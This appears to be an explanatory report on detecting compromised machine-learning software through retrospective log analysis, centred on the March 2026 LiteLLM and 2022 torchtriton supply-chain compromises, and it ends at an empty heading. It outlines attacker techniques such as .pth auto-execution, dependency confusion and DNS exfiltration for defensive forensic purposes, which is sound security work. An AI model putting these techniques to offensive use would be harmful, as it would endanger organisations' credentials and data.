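# Detecting Compromised Machine Learning Software through Retrospective Log Analysis

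## Machine learning software supply chains and the records they leave

The software supply chain of a machine learning system is the outside code, tools and services used to build and run it, such as programming libraries, the public sites that distribute them, ready-made models, the automated systems that assemble releases, and rented computers. Attackers sometimes plant malicious code in this chain so that the organisations relying on it install the code themselves. It can take hours or months to discover the tampering. Every organisation that used the software then has to work out whether it ran the malicious code and what it lost.

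Retrospective log review is the usual way to find a compromise that nobody noticed when it happened. It means searching stored records for signs of the compromise. A log is a time-stamped list of events that a program writes as it runs. Most logs are kept for purposes other than catching intruders, such as finding bugs or tracking who changed a setting.

### From package registry to data store

A company might adapt a freely downloadable language model to its own support tickets and offer the result to customers. Its engineers list the libraries they want, and an installer called pip downloads them from PyPI. PyPI is the main package registry for Python, a public service from which anyone can download software packages. Most of those libraries need other libraries, so pip downloads these too. A package installed only because another package needs it is called a transitive dependency. By installing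 all these packages, the company trusts PyPI and everyone who can publish a new version of any of the packages. Its engineers have never heard of most of these people.

The company's own code then goes to a CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and releases software. An outside firm such as GitHub often hosts the pipeline, which also uses tools written by others. The pipeline, its host and these tools may all have access to valuable credentials. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that these pipelines hold credentials for package registries, model registries and production machines, and that a single pipeline may publish Python packages, export models and deploy the live service's settings.

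The pipeline usually produces a container image, a file that bundles a program with the libraries it needs so that it runs the same way anywhere. Most teams start from a base image, often one published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, and add their own layers, so they trust the publisher for everything already inside. There is no single list of the final contents, which makes it harder to find out months later whether the image contained a particular package.

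The image runs on a training cluster, a group of machines with graphics processors, often rented from a cloud provider. The company downloads the base model to the cluster from a hub such as Hugging Face, and so trusts whoever uploaded it. It then runs the trained model on a model server, a program such as vLLM that loads the model and answers requests over the network. Some companies also run an AI gateway, a server that passes requests to many model providers and holds the keys for them. The company keeps model files, customer documents and logs in a data store such as Amazon S3, where it relies on Amazon and on the secrecy of its own access keys.

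Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much code this arrangement involves. They chose 48 open-source projects with documented production use, including at least one for every job in such a system, and resolved their dependencies with each language's own package manager. The projects have 4,664 direct dependencies and 11,508 transitive ones. Together they come to about 392 million lines of code, with 82.6 million in the chosen projects and 309 million in their dependencies, or nearly four lines of dependency code for every line in the projects themselves.

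The total is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. No company needs to run all 48 projects, and much of the code in any library never executes in a given system. But Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace transitive dependencies for C and C++ components, and they left out anything a system loads only while running, such as graphics drivers. The package count matters more than the line count to someone reading logs, because each package is a separate name to search for, with its own versions and publishers.

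### Ways in

*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) gives a general classification of these attacks, covering 107 attack vectors according to Cesarano and Monperrus's summary. A reviewer can work from a much shorter list, sorted by where each attack is likely to leave traces.

An attacker with a stolen publishing credential can release a new version of a package that people already use, as happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a popular Python package for calling language models. The new version has the right name and comes from the right source. Many installations also take whatever version is newest, including 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The same month, attackers tricked a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million weekly downloads, and used the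 maintainer's account to publish versions that installed a backdoor. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that those versions were available for less than three hours.

Typosquatting requires no theft. The attacker registers a name close to that of a well-known package and waits for somebody to mistype the original. Most malware on PyPI still arrives in new packages, either typosquats or packages that the attacker hopes to persuade people to install. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, which helps malicious ones go unnoticed.

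Many companies keep internal packages that exist on no public registry. An attacker who guesses the name of one, or finds it in published code or shipped software, can register that name publicly and upload a malicious "new version". SLSA (2024), a project that sets security levels for software builds, describes how the attacker then waits for a misconfigured build to fetch the public package instead of the private one. This technique is called dependency confusion. The package name in the install output looks familiar, and only the download address shows the substitution.

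A tampered build can produce a malicious release from clean source code. An attacker who controls a CI/CD pipeline can add code during the build, and the result will still carry a valid signature because the legitimate system produced it. One common entry point is a GitHub setting called pull_request_target, which can let a stranger's proposed change trigger a job that has access to the project's secrets. Vanderlee and Carrera describe how a group that Google tracks as UNC6780 abused this setting in some of its attacks between February and May 2026. In several of the cases they worked on, the group tried to move from compromised AI software into the rest of the victim's network.

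Unlike most ordinary data files, model files in some formats can carry instructions that execute when a program opens them, and some model repositories include their own Python code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes how an attacker might exploit such code by copying a harmless model, altering its code, and uploading the copy as an improved version. The altered code runs once a user loads the model with the option trust_remote_code switched on. An attacker who hijacked a maintainer's account could make the same change in the original repository. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model, can also change the model's behaviour without altering the base weights. Scanning model files helps, but *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply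 Chain* (2026) argues that it misses risks in how developers load a model and pass it on in their own code. A reviewer therefore needs the loading script as well as the model file.

Exploiting a server differs from the other attacks because it doesn't require tampering with the software. The company installs genuine software that contains a flaw, and an attacker sends the server a request that exploits it. Cyber security agencies from eight countries warn in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) that several major AI frameworks and libraries have had critical flaws of this sort, some of which could let an attacker steal access tokens or run arbitrary code. Install records will look normal in such a case. Any evidence will be in the server's own logs and in what the server process did after the request.

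An attack through one of these routes can lead to an attack through another. Malware in one package steals a developer's publishing token, the attacker uses the token to poison a second package, and the cycle repeats. Sonatype's *A History of Software Supply Chain Attacks* lists a self-spreading attack of August 2026 that reached 2,225 package versions on npm, the JavaScript registry, and stole credentials from developers and pipelines as it spread. Vanderlee and Carrera cite figures from the Open Source Security Foundation showing that the number of malicious packages identified rose by 1,444 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Better searching may explain some of that rise, but few people in the field seem to think it explains most of it.

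### What one entry contains

Install output is the most direct evidence that a package reached a machine. pip's *Installation Report* describes a detailed version, in which each entry gives a package's name and version, the address it came from, usually a hash of the file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), and whether the user requested it. In the worked example, pydantic 1.9.1 is marked "requested: true", while typing_extensions 4.2.0 is marked "false" because it was installed as a dependency. pip writes this report only if someone adds the --report option to the command. Otherwise, the output is just the text pip prints during installation, which the developer's machine or the pipeline's host may or may not keep. The registry also has download counts, but a count alone does not identify the organisations behind it.

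Process events show which programs started on a machine. On Windows, a component called Sysmon can write one for each new process. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* lists the contents as the full command line, the parent process that launched it, hashes, and an identifier that also appears in the records of that process's network activity. Such an identifier is a join key, a value that two logs share and that lets a reviewer link their entries. The parent process is often the useful part. For example, a command shell that pip launched during an installation is worth investigating, though many legitimate packages also launch one. Training clusters mostly run Linux, where auditing tools produce comparable records. The company's security team normally holds these events, sometimes through an outside vendor.

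DNS logs record when a machine looks up the network address behind a domain name, which most programs do before they connect anywhere. Zeek's *dns.log* gives an example entry from Zeek, a free network monitor. At 23:00:41 UTC on 30 March 2026, the machine at 172.17.0.2 queried the server at 1.1.1.1 for zeek.org and got back two addresses. The entry's connection identifier also appears in Zeek's separate log of connections. If the name had belonged to an attacker, the entry would have shown which machine looked it up and when. Whoever runs the network or the name server holds the log. Zeek cannot read encrypted lookups, which are now common.

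Some networks also send web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes requests on behalf of the machines behind it. A proxy log entry can add the full web address and the user agent, a line of text identifying the requesting program. Sumo Logic, which sells log analysis, recommends keeping both. Malware can put any text in the user agent, but much of it does not imitate a browser well.

Cloud audit logs record actions in a rented environment, and the cloud provider writes them. A sample entry in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* shows a user named Mary_Major starting a logging service at 21:33:41 UTC on 19 July 2023. It also gives the access key, the network address 192.0.2.0 and the command-line tool that sent the request. Such details are some of the best evidence available for tracing a stolen key. By default, however, AWS records management events, such as changes to permissions,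 but not data events, which include reads of individual files in S3. A thief who used a valid key to copy a training set could therefore leave no record of the copying.

Application logs come from the company's own software and vary the most. For a model server, Cesarano and Monperrus list requests, model outputs, retrieved documents, calls to outside tools, response times and errors. The company holds these logs if it runs the server. Otherwise, an outside provider may hold them. The logs rarely include the exact version of each component used to produce an answer, so it is hard to connect a strange output to a particular model file or prompt.

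### Live detection and retrospective review

The same entries can serve two purposes. In live detection, software compares each event with a set of rules as it arrives and raises an alert if one matches. For example, Splunk's *Data Source* lists a rule for network traffic during the build of a Python package. Someone has to think of each rule beforehand, and it has to raise few enough alerts that people still read them.

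Retrospective review searches old logs using information that was not available when they were recorded. Once researchers have analyzed a malicious release, they publish indicators of compromise, which are specific traces of a known attack such as a domain name, a file name or a hash. A lookup of an obscure domain may not have warranted an alert at the time, but if that domain appears on a published list a week later, the same log entry can become key evidence of a compromise. This method finds attacks only after the damage is done, and only if the relevant entries were logged and kept.

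Retrospective analysis can also mean searching more than one log store. Companies usually run their alerts from a SIEM, a platform that gathers security logs and searches them. The government guidance *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* suggests that teams hunting for intruders start with its list of priority events, but it strongly discourages using the SIEM to store every log. The entry that a reviewer needs may be in a cheaper archive that no alert rule has searched.

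### The order of questions

A review must determine whether the organization was exposed, whether the compromised code ran, what data left its systems, and where anyone used the stolen credentials. Answering these questions in this order saves work because each answer narrows the next search.

Suppose a registry carried a malicious release from 10:00 to 13:00. The exposure window, the period in which an installation could have received the compromised software, is those three hours plus any later time when a company's own cache still served the file. The company searches install output and container images for the package and version, and finds it in two pipeline jobs and on one laptop. For an exploited server, the company would first check whether a vulnerable version was running and whether the attacker could reach it.

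The next question is whether the malicious code ran. Some malware runs during installation, so evidence that a machine installed the package is nearly enough to show that the code ran. Other malware runs only when a program imports the package or loads the model. One of the two jobs may have only downloaded the file, while process events could show that the other job and the laptop ran it.

The reviewer then looks for exfiltration from those two machines, the sending of stolen data to a system the attacker controls. DNS and proxy logs may show a connection to a listed domain, but they seldom show what was sent because the traffic is usually encrypted. The reviewer therefore has to infer what the attacker could have obtained based on what the malicious process could read, such as the cloud keys on the laptop and the publishing token in the pipeline job.

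To answer the last question, the reviewer has to check other systems. Cloud audit logs may show the laptop's key in use from an unfamiliar address, and a package registry may show a release that nobody on the team made. The company should not wait for these checks to replace the keys, which it can do as soon as it knows a machine was exposed. Unlike the first search, which covers a few hours on a Tuesday, the last search has no obvious end date, because an attacker can keep a long-lived token and use it months later if nobody has revoked it.

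## Finding which machines installed a compromised release

A review starts by finding every machine that installed the malicious release. The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 shows how that search works and how it can go wrong. The registry, the maintainers, the company that discovered the malware and another company that searched its own pipelines published accounts of the compromise, but their accounts disagree on details that affect the search.

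### Two releases with different triggers

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. The attackers were probably UNC6780, also called TeamPCP. The maintainers believe the attackers got the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system.

Developers can use LiteLLM as a library in their own programs or run it as a proxy, a type of AI gateway. In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in one of the proxy's files. *LiteLLM Hack*, by FutureSearch, the company that discovered the malware, explains that this code ran only if a program imported the proxy. A developer who used only the library could install 1.82.7 and never run the malware.

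Version 1.82.8 contained the same code and a new file, litellm_init.pth. Whenever Python starts, it executes any line beginning with "import" in the .pth files in its installed packages folder. The new file used this feature to launch the malware, so starting any Python program in the same environment would run the malware, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

The malware in 1.82.8 first runs the next time Python starts after the installation, because the pip process that writes the .pth file is already running. FutureSearch argues that installing the release was enough to run the malware, since pip is itself a Python program, but this is slightly too strong. A pipeline job that installs packages and then runs tests starts Python again within a few seconds. But a container build can end right after the installation, and the malware then first runs when someone starts the container, possibly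 on another machine with more valuable credentials.

Once running, the malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.7 used the domain checkmarx.zone, and the new file in 1.82.8 used models.litellm.cloud. Neither domain belongs to the company its name suggests.

### How a crashing laptop exposed the attack

PyPI's advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduces, credits the discovery to Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* is a transcript of his investigation. At 10:58 UTC, six minutes after the upload of 1.82.8, the code editor Cursor started an MCP server on McMahon's laptop. An MCP server is a program that gives an AI assistant access to a tool or a data source. Cursor launched it with uvx, a command that downloads a Python program and its dependencies, then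 runs it. The server needed LiteLLM but did not specify a version, so uvx fetched the newest.

A bug in the malware then exposed it. The .pth file started a second Python process to do the stealing. When that process started, it read the same .pth file and launched a third, and so on. About 11,000 processes were running when McMahon forced the laptop to shut down at 11:09.

McMahon investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at first concluded that the processes were harmless and probably its own. The forced shutdown had left no diagnostic record of the crash, but McMahon had taken a photo of the screen that showed the first characters of the encoded program all these processes were running. By 11:40 the agent had found the malicious file in the cache of uv, the package installer that includes uvx. At 11:58 McMahon downloaded 1.82.8 again inside an isolated container, confirmed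 that PyPI was still serving the malware, and reported it.

Cursor's log showed that the malicious copy of LiteLLM came through the MCP server, which FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes as mostly deprecated. FutureSearch's main project restricted LiteLLM to an old, safe version, so a check of that project alone would have found nothing wrong.

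### Who could have received it

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists as at risk any installation that did not pin LiteLLM's version, container images built without pinning it, and other software that pulled in LiteLLM as an unpinned transitive dependency. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its build pins the version of each dependency. The compromise also did not affect users of the hosted LiteLLM Cloud service, people who installed from source on GitHub, or anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier.

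Transitive dependencies considerably widened the group of machines that could have installed a compromised release. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88 per cent) accepted the malicious versions. The most common rule, in 1,388 packages, set a minimum version and no maximum. Only 209 packages required an exact safe version, and another 74 set an upper limit low enough to exclude the malicious ones. Someone still had to install one of the accepting packages while the malicious versions were available. The count may also understate the exposure, because FutureSearch did not include packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package.

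### When the exposure window closed

The published end times differ by more than four and a half hours. They come from accounts by PyPI, LiteLLM and FutureSearch, an alert from NHS England, the *Security Alert* from Singapore's national supercomputing centre (NSCC), Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* and Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Most of these times refer to the quarantine, when PyPI blocked downloads of the package.

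| End time on 24 March (UTC) | Given by | What happened or ended then |
|---|---|---|
| About 11:19 | LiteLLM | Quarantine, "about 40 minutes" after the first upload |
| 11:25 | FutureSearch | Quarantine |
| 12:44 | Script in LiteLLM's advisory | Default search period |
| About 13:11 | PyPI | Quarantine, 2 hours 32 minutes after upload |
| About 13:30 | Comet | Approximate exposure window |
| 13:38 | NHS England, Snyk | Quarantine |
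| 16:00 | LiteLLM, NSCC | Period in which users should check their installations |

The 40-minute figure cannot be right if McMahon downloaded 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI's timeline also puts the first malware report 79 minutes after upload, and the quarantine 72 minutes after that. Because PyPI runs the registry and its timeline fits McMahon's, the best estimate for the quarantine is about 13:11. Nobody has explained the 13:38 time in the other alerts.

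This error could cause a search to miss most of the downloads. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions up to 11:25, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 in the whole window. If the two counts are comparable, about 72,000 downloads came after 11:25, when FutureSearch thought the danger had passed.

A searcher should use the widest window, which ends at 16:00. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's team and PyPI had deleted the packages by then, so nobody could download them from PyPI afterwards. Searching a few extra hours of jobs takes little work, and a missed job could leave an attacker with working credentials. The 16:00 cutoff applies only to downloads from PyPI itself, not to copies in a company's own cache.

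### Searching pipeline output

Pipelines are a good place to start, since they install packages many times a day and their hosts usually keep each job's output for a while. The searcher lists the organisation's repositories, selects the jobs that ran in the window, fetches each job's output and searches it for the malicious versions. The searcher then traces every hit to whatever the job built. LiteLLM's advisory includes two scripts contributed by Zach Fury, one for GitHub and one for GitLab, that automate everything except the tracing. They are short and readable, but each step can miss an installation.

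The GitHub script first requests a list of the organisation's repositories. The list includes only repositories covered by the user's access token, so if the token has too few permissions, the script misses some repositories without warning. The GitLab script deliberately skips archived projects, even though one could have run a job on 24 March before being archived.

Both scripts then select jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC on the day the user runs the script. Someone who ran one unchanged on 25 March would have searched the wrong day. LiteLLM tells users to adjust the window, but if they correct only the date, the search will still end 27 minutes before PyPI's quarantine and more than three hours before the end of the period LiteLLM advises checking. At the average rate for the whole window, roughly 780 downloads a minute, about 21,000 downloads would fall in those 27 minutes.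 The early 08:00 start is worth keeping because a job that began at 10:30 could have installed LiteLLM at 10:45.

The GitHub script can also miss an installation if someone reran the workflow. The script first selects workflow runs, each of which can contain several jobs, by their start time, and GitHub resets that time when someone repeats a run. Suppose a run installed 1.82.7 at 11:00 and a developer repeated it at 17:00. GitHub now gives its start time as 17:00, so the script discards the whole run, including the job from 11:00, even with the window widened to 16:00. It is safer to select runs from a much longer period and apply the time limit to the individual jobs.

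Next, the script downloads the output of each job it has selected. GitHub may refuse the request (error 403), fail to find the log (404) or report that the log no longer exists (410), which happens once it has expired. In all three cases the script substitutes an empty text, which it treats the same as a log it has read and found clean. The GitLab script does the same for errors 403 and 404.

Suppose an organisation ran 400 jobs in the window and GitHub has deleted the logs of 60. If the other 340 logs contain no hits, the script prints "No matches found", and the user cannot tell that 60 logs were never read. The script prints the same message if GitHub has deleted all 400. A few lines of code would fix this by recording each job as a hit, clean or unreadable, and printing all three totals.

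In the last automated step, the script searches the text for the pattern `litellm[=\-](\d+\.\d+\.\d+)`, which requires the package name, a single equals sign or hyphen, and three numbers separated by dots. This suits pip, which joins the name and version with a hyphen. Other installers use different formats, and so does pip when the package is already present.

| Tool | Typical line in the output | Does the pattern find it? |
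|---|---|---|
| pip | `Downloading litellm-1.82.7-py3-none-any.whl` | Yes |
| pip | `Successfully installed litellm-1.82.7` | Yes |
| pip, package already present | `Requirement already satisfied: litellm in /usr/lib/python3.13/site-packages (1.82.7)` | No |
| uv | `+ litellm==1.82.7` | No |
| uvx | `Downloading litellm (14.9MiB)` | No |
| Poetry | `Installing litellm (1.82.7)` | No |

The uv line doesn't match because the pattern requires a digit after the first equals sign, and the line has a second equals sign there. The gap is serious, since by FutureSearch's count uv made 8,901 of the 32,464 downloads of version 1.82.8 up to 11:25, or 27 per cent. Some of those downloads went to laptops, and the count doesn't separate them from pipelines.

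Searching for every line that contains both "litellm" and either "1.82.7" or "1.82.8", then reading the results, is simpler and works better. This finds every line in the table except the one from uvx, which McMahon found in Cursor's log. That line gives a size but no version, so a searcher has to look for the name alone and work out the version from the time of the download or the files left on the machine. No log search will help if the job ran its installer in quiet mode and printed nothing.

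The looser search will also produce some false alarms. While choosing between versions, pip may download only a release's metadata, a short description of what the release needs, and then settle on a different version. The output will still contain a line beginning "Downloading litellm-1.82.8". The "Successfully installed" line near the end shows which version pip installed.

### From a hit to the machines behind it

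For each hit, the script prints the repository, the job, its start time, a link and the matching lines. The pipeline machine often no longer exists by then, because many hosts create a new one for each job and destroy it when the job ends. The credentials that the job could read may still work, so the searcher should list them anyway.

The searcher then checks whether the job saved anything. If it built a container image, the image registry can show the image's digest, a hash of its contents. The searcher looks for that digest in deployment records to find the machines that ran the image. Tags such as "latest" are less useful because somebody may have since moved them to a newer image.

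An affected image can also become the base for other images. Those later builds may start after the window has closed, and their output may contain only the "already satisfied" line, or nothing at all if the build system reused a stored layer instead of running pip again. A search by date and version string will miss these builds. To find them, investigators have to trace the digest of each affected image to the images built on it.

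### Evidence outside the pipeline logs

A lockfile records the exact version and hash of every package that a project should install, including transitive dependencies. FutureSearch concludes that a project was safe if its lockfile predated the attack and nobody regenerated it during the window. PyPI adds that the output of `pip freeze` does not count as a lockfile, because it contains versions but no hashes.

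A lockfile shows what an installation should have contained, which may differ from what was installed. A plain pip install ignores the lockfile, as uvx did on McMahon's laptop. A developer might also have regenerated the file at noon on 24 March and reversed the change that evening, so investigators need to check its history as well as its current contents. A library's lockfile doesn't control which dependency versions people get when they install the library elsewhere, because their installer follows the looser version rules in the published package.

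Lockfiles also need their own search pattern. Corgea (2026), a security company, suggests a pattern that matches only when the version directly follows the package name, with or without equals signs between them. This works for a requirements file but fails on the uv and Poetry lockfiles that the same command searches, because those put the name and version on separate lines.

A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components of a program or a machine. With a good one that includes transitive dependencies, investigators can find affected machines in seconds. But an inventory records only what was installed when it was made. One from 23 March shows the old version, and one from 26 March may show a clean replacement. The command "pip show litellm" also reports only the currently installed version, and it examines only one Python environment on a machine that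 may have dozens. Build machines that existed for ten minutes usually appear in no inventory.

Package caches can preserve evidence after the environment is gone. McMahon's agent found two copies of the malicious file in uv's cache, and SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that these caches survive rebuilds. FutureSearch suggests searching pip's cache for litellm_init.pth too, but a search by file name finds nothing even when the malicious release is there, because pip stores each download as a single compressed file under a scrambled name. The searcher would have to open the stored files or compare their hashes. Several published guides tell users to empty their caches, which improves safety but destroys the evidence unless someone copies it first.

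Container images consist of layers, each of which records the files that one build step added or changed. If one step installed 1.82.8 and a later step removed it, the earlier layer still contains the .pth file. Stored images are therefore some of the best evidence available. But many builds install tools and compile code in a temporary first stage, then copy only the results into the final image. The malware could have run in the first stage, stolen the build's credentials and left no trace in the final image.

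Some companies download packages through an internal mirror, a server that keeps its own copies of files from PyPI. The mirror's access log can show which machine requested 1.82.7 and when, regardless of what the installer printed. It covers transitive dependencies and short-lived build machines too. The log omits machines that bypass the mirror, such as a developer's laptop running uvx with default settings, which downloads directly from PyPI. It may also miss installations from a machine's local cache, since those need no download.

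Registry download counts are anonymous, so they are the weakest evidence about any one company. They are also a poor count of victims. PyPI's count of 119,000 downloads presumably includes McMahon's own test download at 11:58. Some of the 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 may have been made by mirrors or security scanners that never installed the package, and one mirror may have passed its copy to hundreds of machines, but FutureSearch treats each download as one environment where the malware ran.

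### Comet's audit of its own repositories

Comet's tool for developing AI applications, Opik, depends directly on LiteLLM, so Comet had reason to suspect that it had installed a compromised release. It checked every active repository in its GitHub organisation (more than 50) and read pip's download lines in the job output to find the exact LiteLLM version that each workflow run had installed. Two workflows had installed a compromised version. Comet reports that the credentials exposed in both were only for testing, and that it replaced them within hours, before it had finished investigating.

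It also sent every engineer, product manager and solutions engineer a script that looked for LiteLLM in all the Python environments in their home folder. The newest version it found was 1.82.4, so no machine had a compromised copy at the time of the scan. The script would have missed a compromised copy in an environment that somebody had already deleted or upgraded. It also flags every version from 1.82.7 upwards, which was reasonable that week but would now wrongly flag 1.83.0, which is clean.

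Comet's audit found that repositories with a lockfile from Poetry or uv were completely protected, while those that ran a bare pip install were vulnerable. Comet also happened to find that some workflows made their API keys available to every step of a job, including the step that installed packages, when only one later step needed them.

Comet's result is credible, partly because it searched the logs soon after the attack, but some uncertainty remains. The method relied on pip's output, so it could have missed an installation by uv without a lockfile, and Comet does not report how many logs it could not read. The search window, roughly 09:00 to 13:30, covers PyPI's estimate of the quarantine but ends before 16:00.

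### CloudSEK's reconstruction

The largest figures appeared five months later, in August 2026, when CloudSEK, a security company that sells monitoring for AI systems, published a dataset covering more than 2,500 companies and about 434,000 CI/CD pipelines. CloudSEK describes the numbers as "reconstructed exposure" and warns that they don't prove attackers compromised every listed company or stole every credential. Many readers nevertheless took them as a count of the LiteLLM attack's victims.

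CloudSEK obtained the records through what it calls its intelligence sources, not from the companies, and then matched them to organisations. The records cover compromised builds of LiteLLM and of two security scanners, Trivy and KICS. CloudSEK rates its confidence in each match, but a "high" rating means only that the record probably belongs to the named company. To confirm a compromise, it requires separate proof that the malicious code ran, that data left, or that someone used the stolen access.

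SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the organisation records and found that 2,085 (95 per cent) showed data collection before 24 March. LiteLLM's malicious versions did not exist yet, so most of the dataset must reflect the Trivy stage of the campaign, which began on 19 March. A company that lost data through Trivy could also have installed LiteLLM, so the other 103 organisations are not a count of LiteLLM victims. SOCRadar describes the 434,000 as captured files, whereas CloudSEK calls them pipelines. The difference could be large because one pipeline can produce many files.

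Whether the dataset shows theft is harder to settle. Kurmi (2026), in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, treats all of it as stolen. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) rejects that reading of its "secrets" column, which may contain duplicates and does not record confirmed thefts. Yet SOCRadar describes the underlying material as files the attackers captured. If that is correct, data left the machines that produced those files, and "exposure" may be too mild a word for many of the records. Outsiders cannot check this because the files came from confidential sources.

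The analysts disagree about what the records contain. Kurmi counts 1,064 organisations that used GitLab and 233 that used Azure DevOps, Microsoft's pipeline service. SOCRadar finds 462 on GitLab and none on Azure DevOps, although only 1,156 of its records name a platform. Because the two analyses of the same dataset differ so much, their figures are useful for little more than a rough sense of scale.

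A company that finds its name on the list has reason to replace its credentials and begin a search. It should use the timestamps to decide where to look. If a record dates from 20 March, the company should look for jobs that ran Trivy, because a search for LiteLLM 1.82.7 will find nothing relevant, however well the script works.

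## Searching stored records for signs of an attack

Install output can show that a machine received a malicious release, but not what the release did. To find that out, investigators search records of network connections, processes and files. If researchers have already analysed the attack, investigators can look for its known traces. Otherwise they have to look for activity that seems out of place, which takes more work and produces many more false alarms.

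### Matching known indicators

Published indicators of compromise range from file hashes and domain names to descriptions of an attacker's tools and habits. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks them by how hard they are for an attacker to change. A hash identifies one file exactly, but the attacker can change it by recompiling the program. Moving to a new domain takes a little more effort. Habits are the hardest to change and the hardest to search for. Published lists of indicators are often short. For APT33, a hacking group the security industry considers state-sponsored, British officials and their industry partners shared seven domains, five network addresses, and nine hashes and email subject lines.

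Differences in log format slow down a search for so few items, which would otherwise take minutes. For *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014), Oprea, Li and colleagues had to clean up two months of web proxy logs from a company with more than 100,000 machines. The devices that collected the logs were in several time zones, so they converted every time to UTC. Most machines had temporary network addresses, which can pass from one laptop to another within a day, so the researchers used the company's address-assignment records to replace each address with a machine name. They also shortened each domain to its last two parts, turning news.nbc.com into nbc.com, assuming that these identify the organisation responsible.

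Smaller differences in spelling also cause missed matches. Analysts often publish domains with brackets, as in h4ck[.]cfd, to prevent accidental clicks, and the searcher has to remove the brackets. DNS ignores capitalization, and some logs add a final dot to domain names. PyPI treats typing_extensions and typing-extensions as the same package, but a text search does not. For domains, the safest rule is to match the listed name and any name that ends with a dot followed by the listed name. An exact match would miss every subdomain, while a plain text search for "h4ck.cfd" would also find "noth4ck.cfd".

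The searcher then checks the domains on the cleaned list against DNS and proxy logs, the file names against process events, and the hashes against file records. This search should run from the start of the exposure window to the present, since a stored container image can start the malware weeks later.

Each hit can lead to another search. Suppose a DNS log shows that a training machine looked up a listed domain at 14:02. The investigator checks what else that machine contacted around that time, finds an unfamiliar, unlisted domain, and searches for other machines that contacted it. Oprea and colleagues automated this process with a program that starts with machines known to be compromised and collects the unusual domains they contacted. It scores each domain partly on how many machines contacted it, how close in time the same machine contacted a known malicious domain, and whether the two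 domains have neighbouring network addresses. If the highest-scoring domain passes a threshold, the program marks it as malicious and every machine that contacted it as compromised, then starts again. It stops when no remaining domain scores highly enough or after a set number of rounds.

In tests on 20 simulated attacks in DNS logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, about 98 per cent of the domains the program flagged belonged to the attacks, and it missed about 6 per cent of the attack domains. The threshold matters a great deal because a mistake in one round spreads to the next. If the program wrongly flags a local restaurant's website, it treats everyone who visited the site as compromised. An investigator who works by hand runs the same risk and should confirm each new domain before using it to extend the search.

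### The torchtriton compromise

PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building neural networks, offers daily test builds called nightlies. In December 2022 the nightlies depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own package index. Somebody uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name, and because pip gave PyPI precedence, it installed that package instead. This is called dependency confusion. According to PyTorch, it affected people who installed a nightly on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December. PyTorch learned of the problem at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December.

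The malicious package contained a program that collected SSH keys, environment variables (which often include access keys), and the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more. It then sent the data out through DNS queries.

A DNS query can carry data because the program that sends it chooses the name to look up. Malware can encode a piece of a stolen file as the first part of a name, such as `a7f3c9.example.com`, and then look up that name. The attacker runs the server that answers for example.com, so they receive every name and can reassemble the file. Many networks that block unfamiliar websites still allow DNS traffic.

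PyTorch published enough detail for users to search several kinds of record.

| Indicator | Records to search | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| h4ck.cfd and its subdomains | DNS logs | The company's own DNS server may never have handled the queries |
| wheezy.io, the DNS server that the malware used | DNS and connection logs | Connection logs may contain only its numerical address |
| A program at `triton/runtime/triton` | Process and file records | Many Linux machines keep no process events |
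| The program's SHA256 hash | File records, stored container images | Someone may have deleted the file |

The choice of DNS server made the attack harder to find. Most machines send their lookups to a server that the company or its provider runs, but this malware sent them to wheezy.io. The company's DNS log might therefore contain a single lookup of wheezy.io and none of the queries that carried the data. A network monitor such as Zeek was more likely to record those queries. PyTorch describes them as encrypted but does not say whether the encryption covered only the stolen data or the whole query. If it covered the whole query, a network monitor would have recorded only connections to the server.

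The volume of queries might have revealed the attack even without a list of indicators. A DNS name can hold only about 250 characters, so a 90,000-byte file needs more than 350 queries, and the malware could take 1,000 files. Few legitimate programs look up that many different names under one obscure domain.

An install record alone cannot show that a victim lost data, because the malware ran only when a program imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. PyTorch gave users a command to check for the malicious file, but its notice put the command after the instructions to uninstall the package and clear pip's cache. Anyone who followed the notice in order would have deleted the file before running the check, and then read "You are not affected". After that, they could find out what had happened only from logs or a stored copy of the machine.

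Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Victims could not check this in their own records, so they still had good reason to replace their keys.

### Where indicators fail

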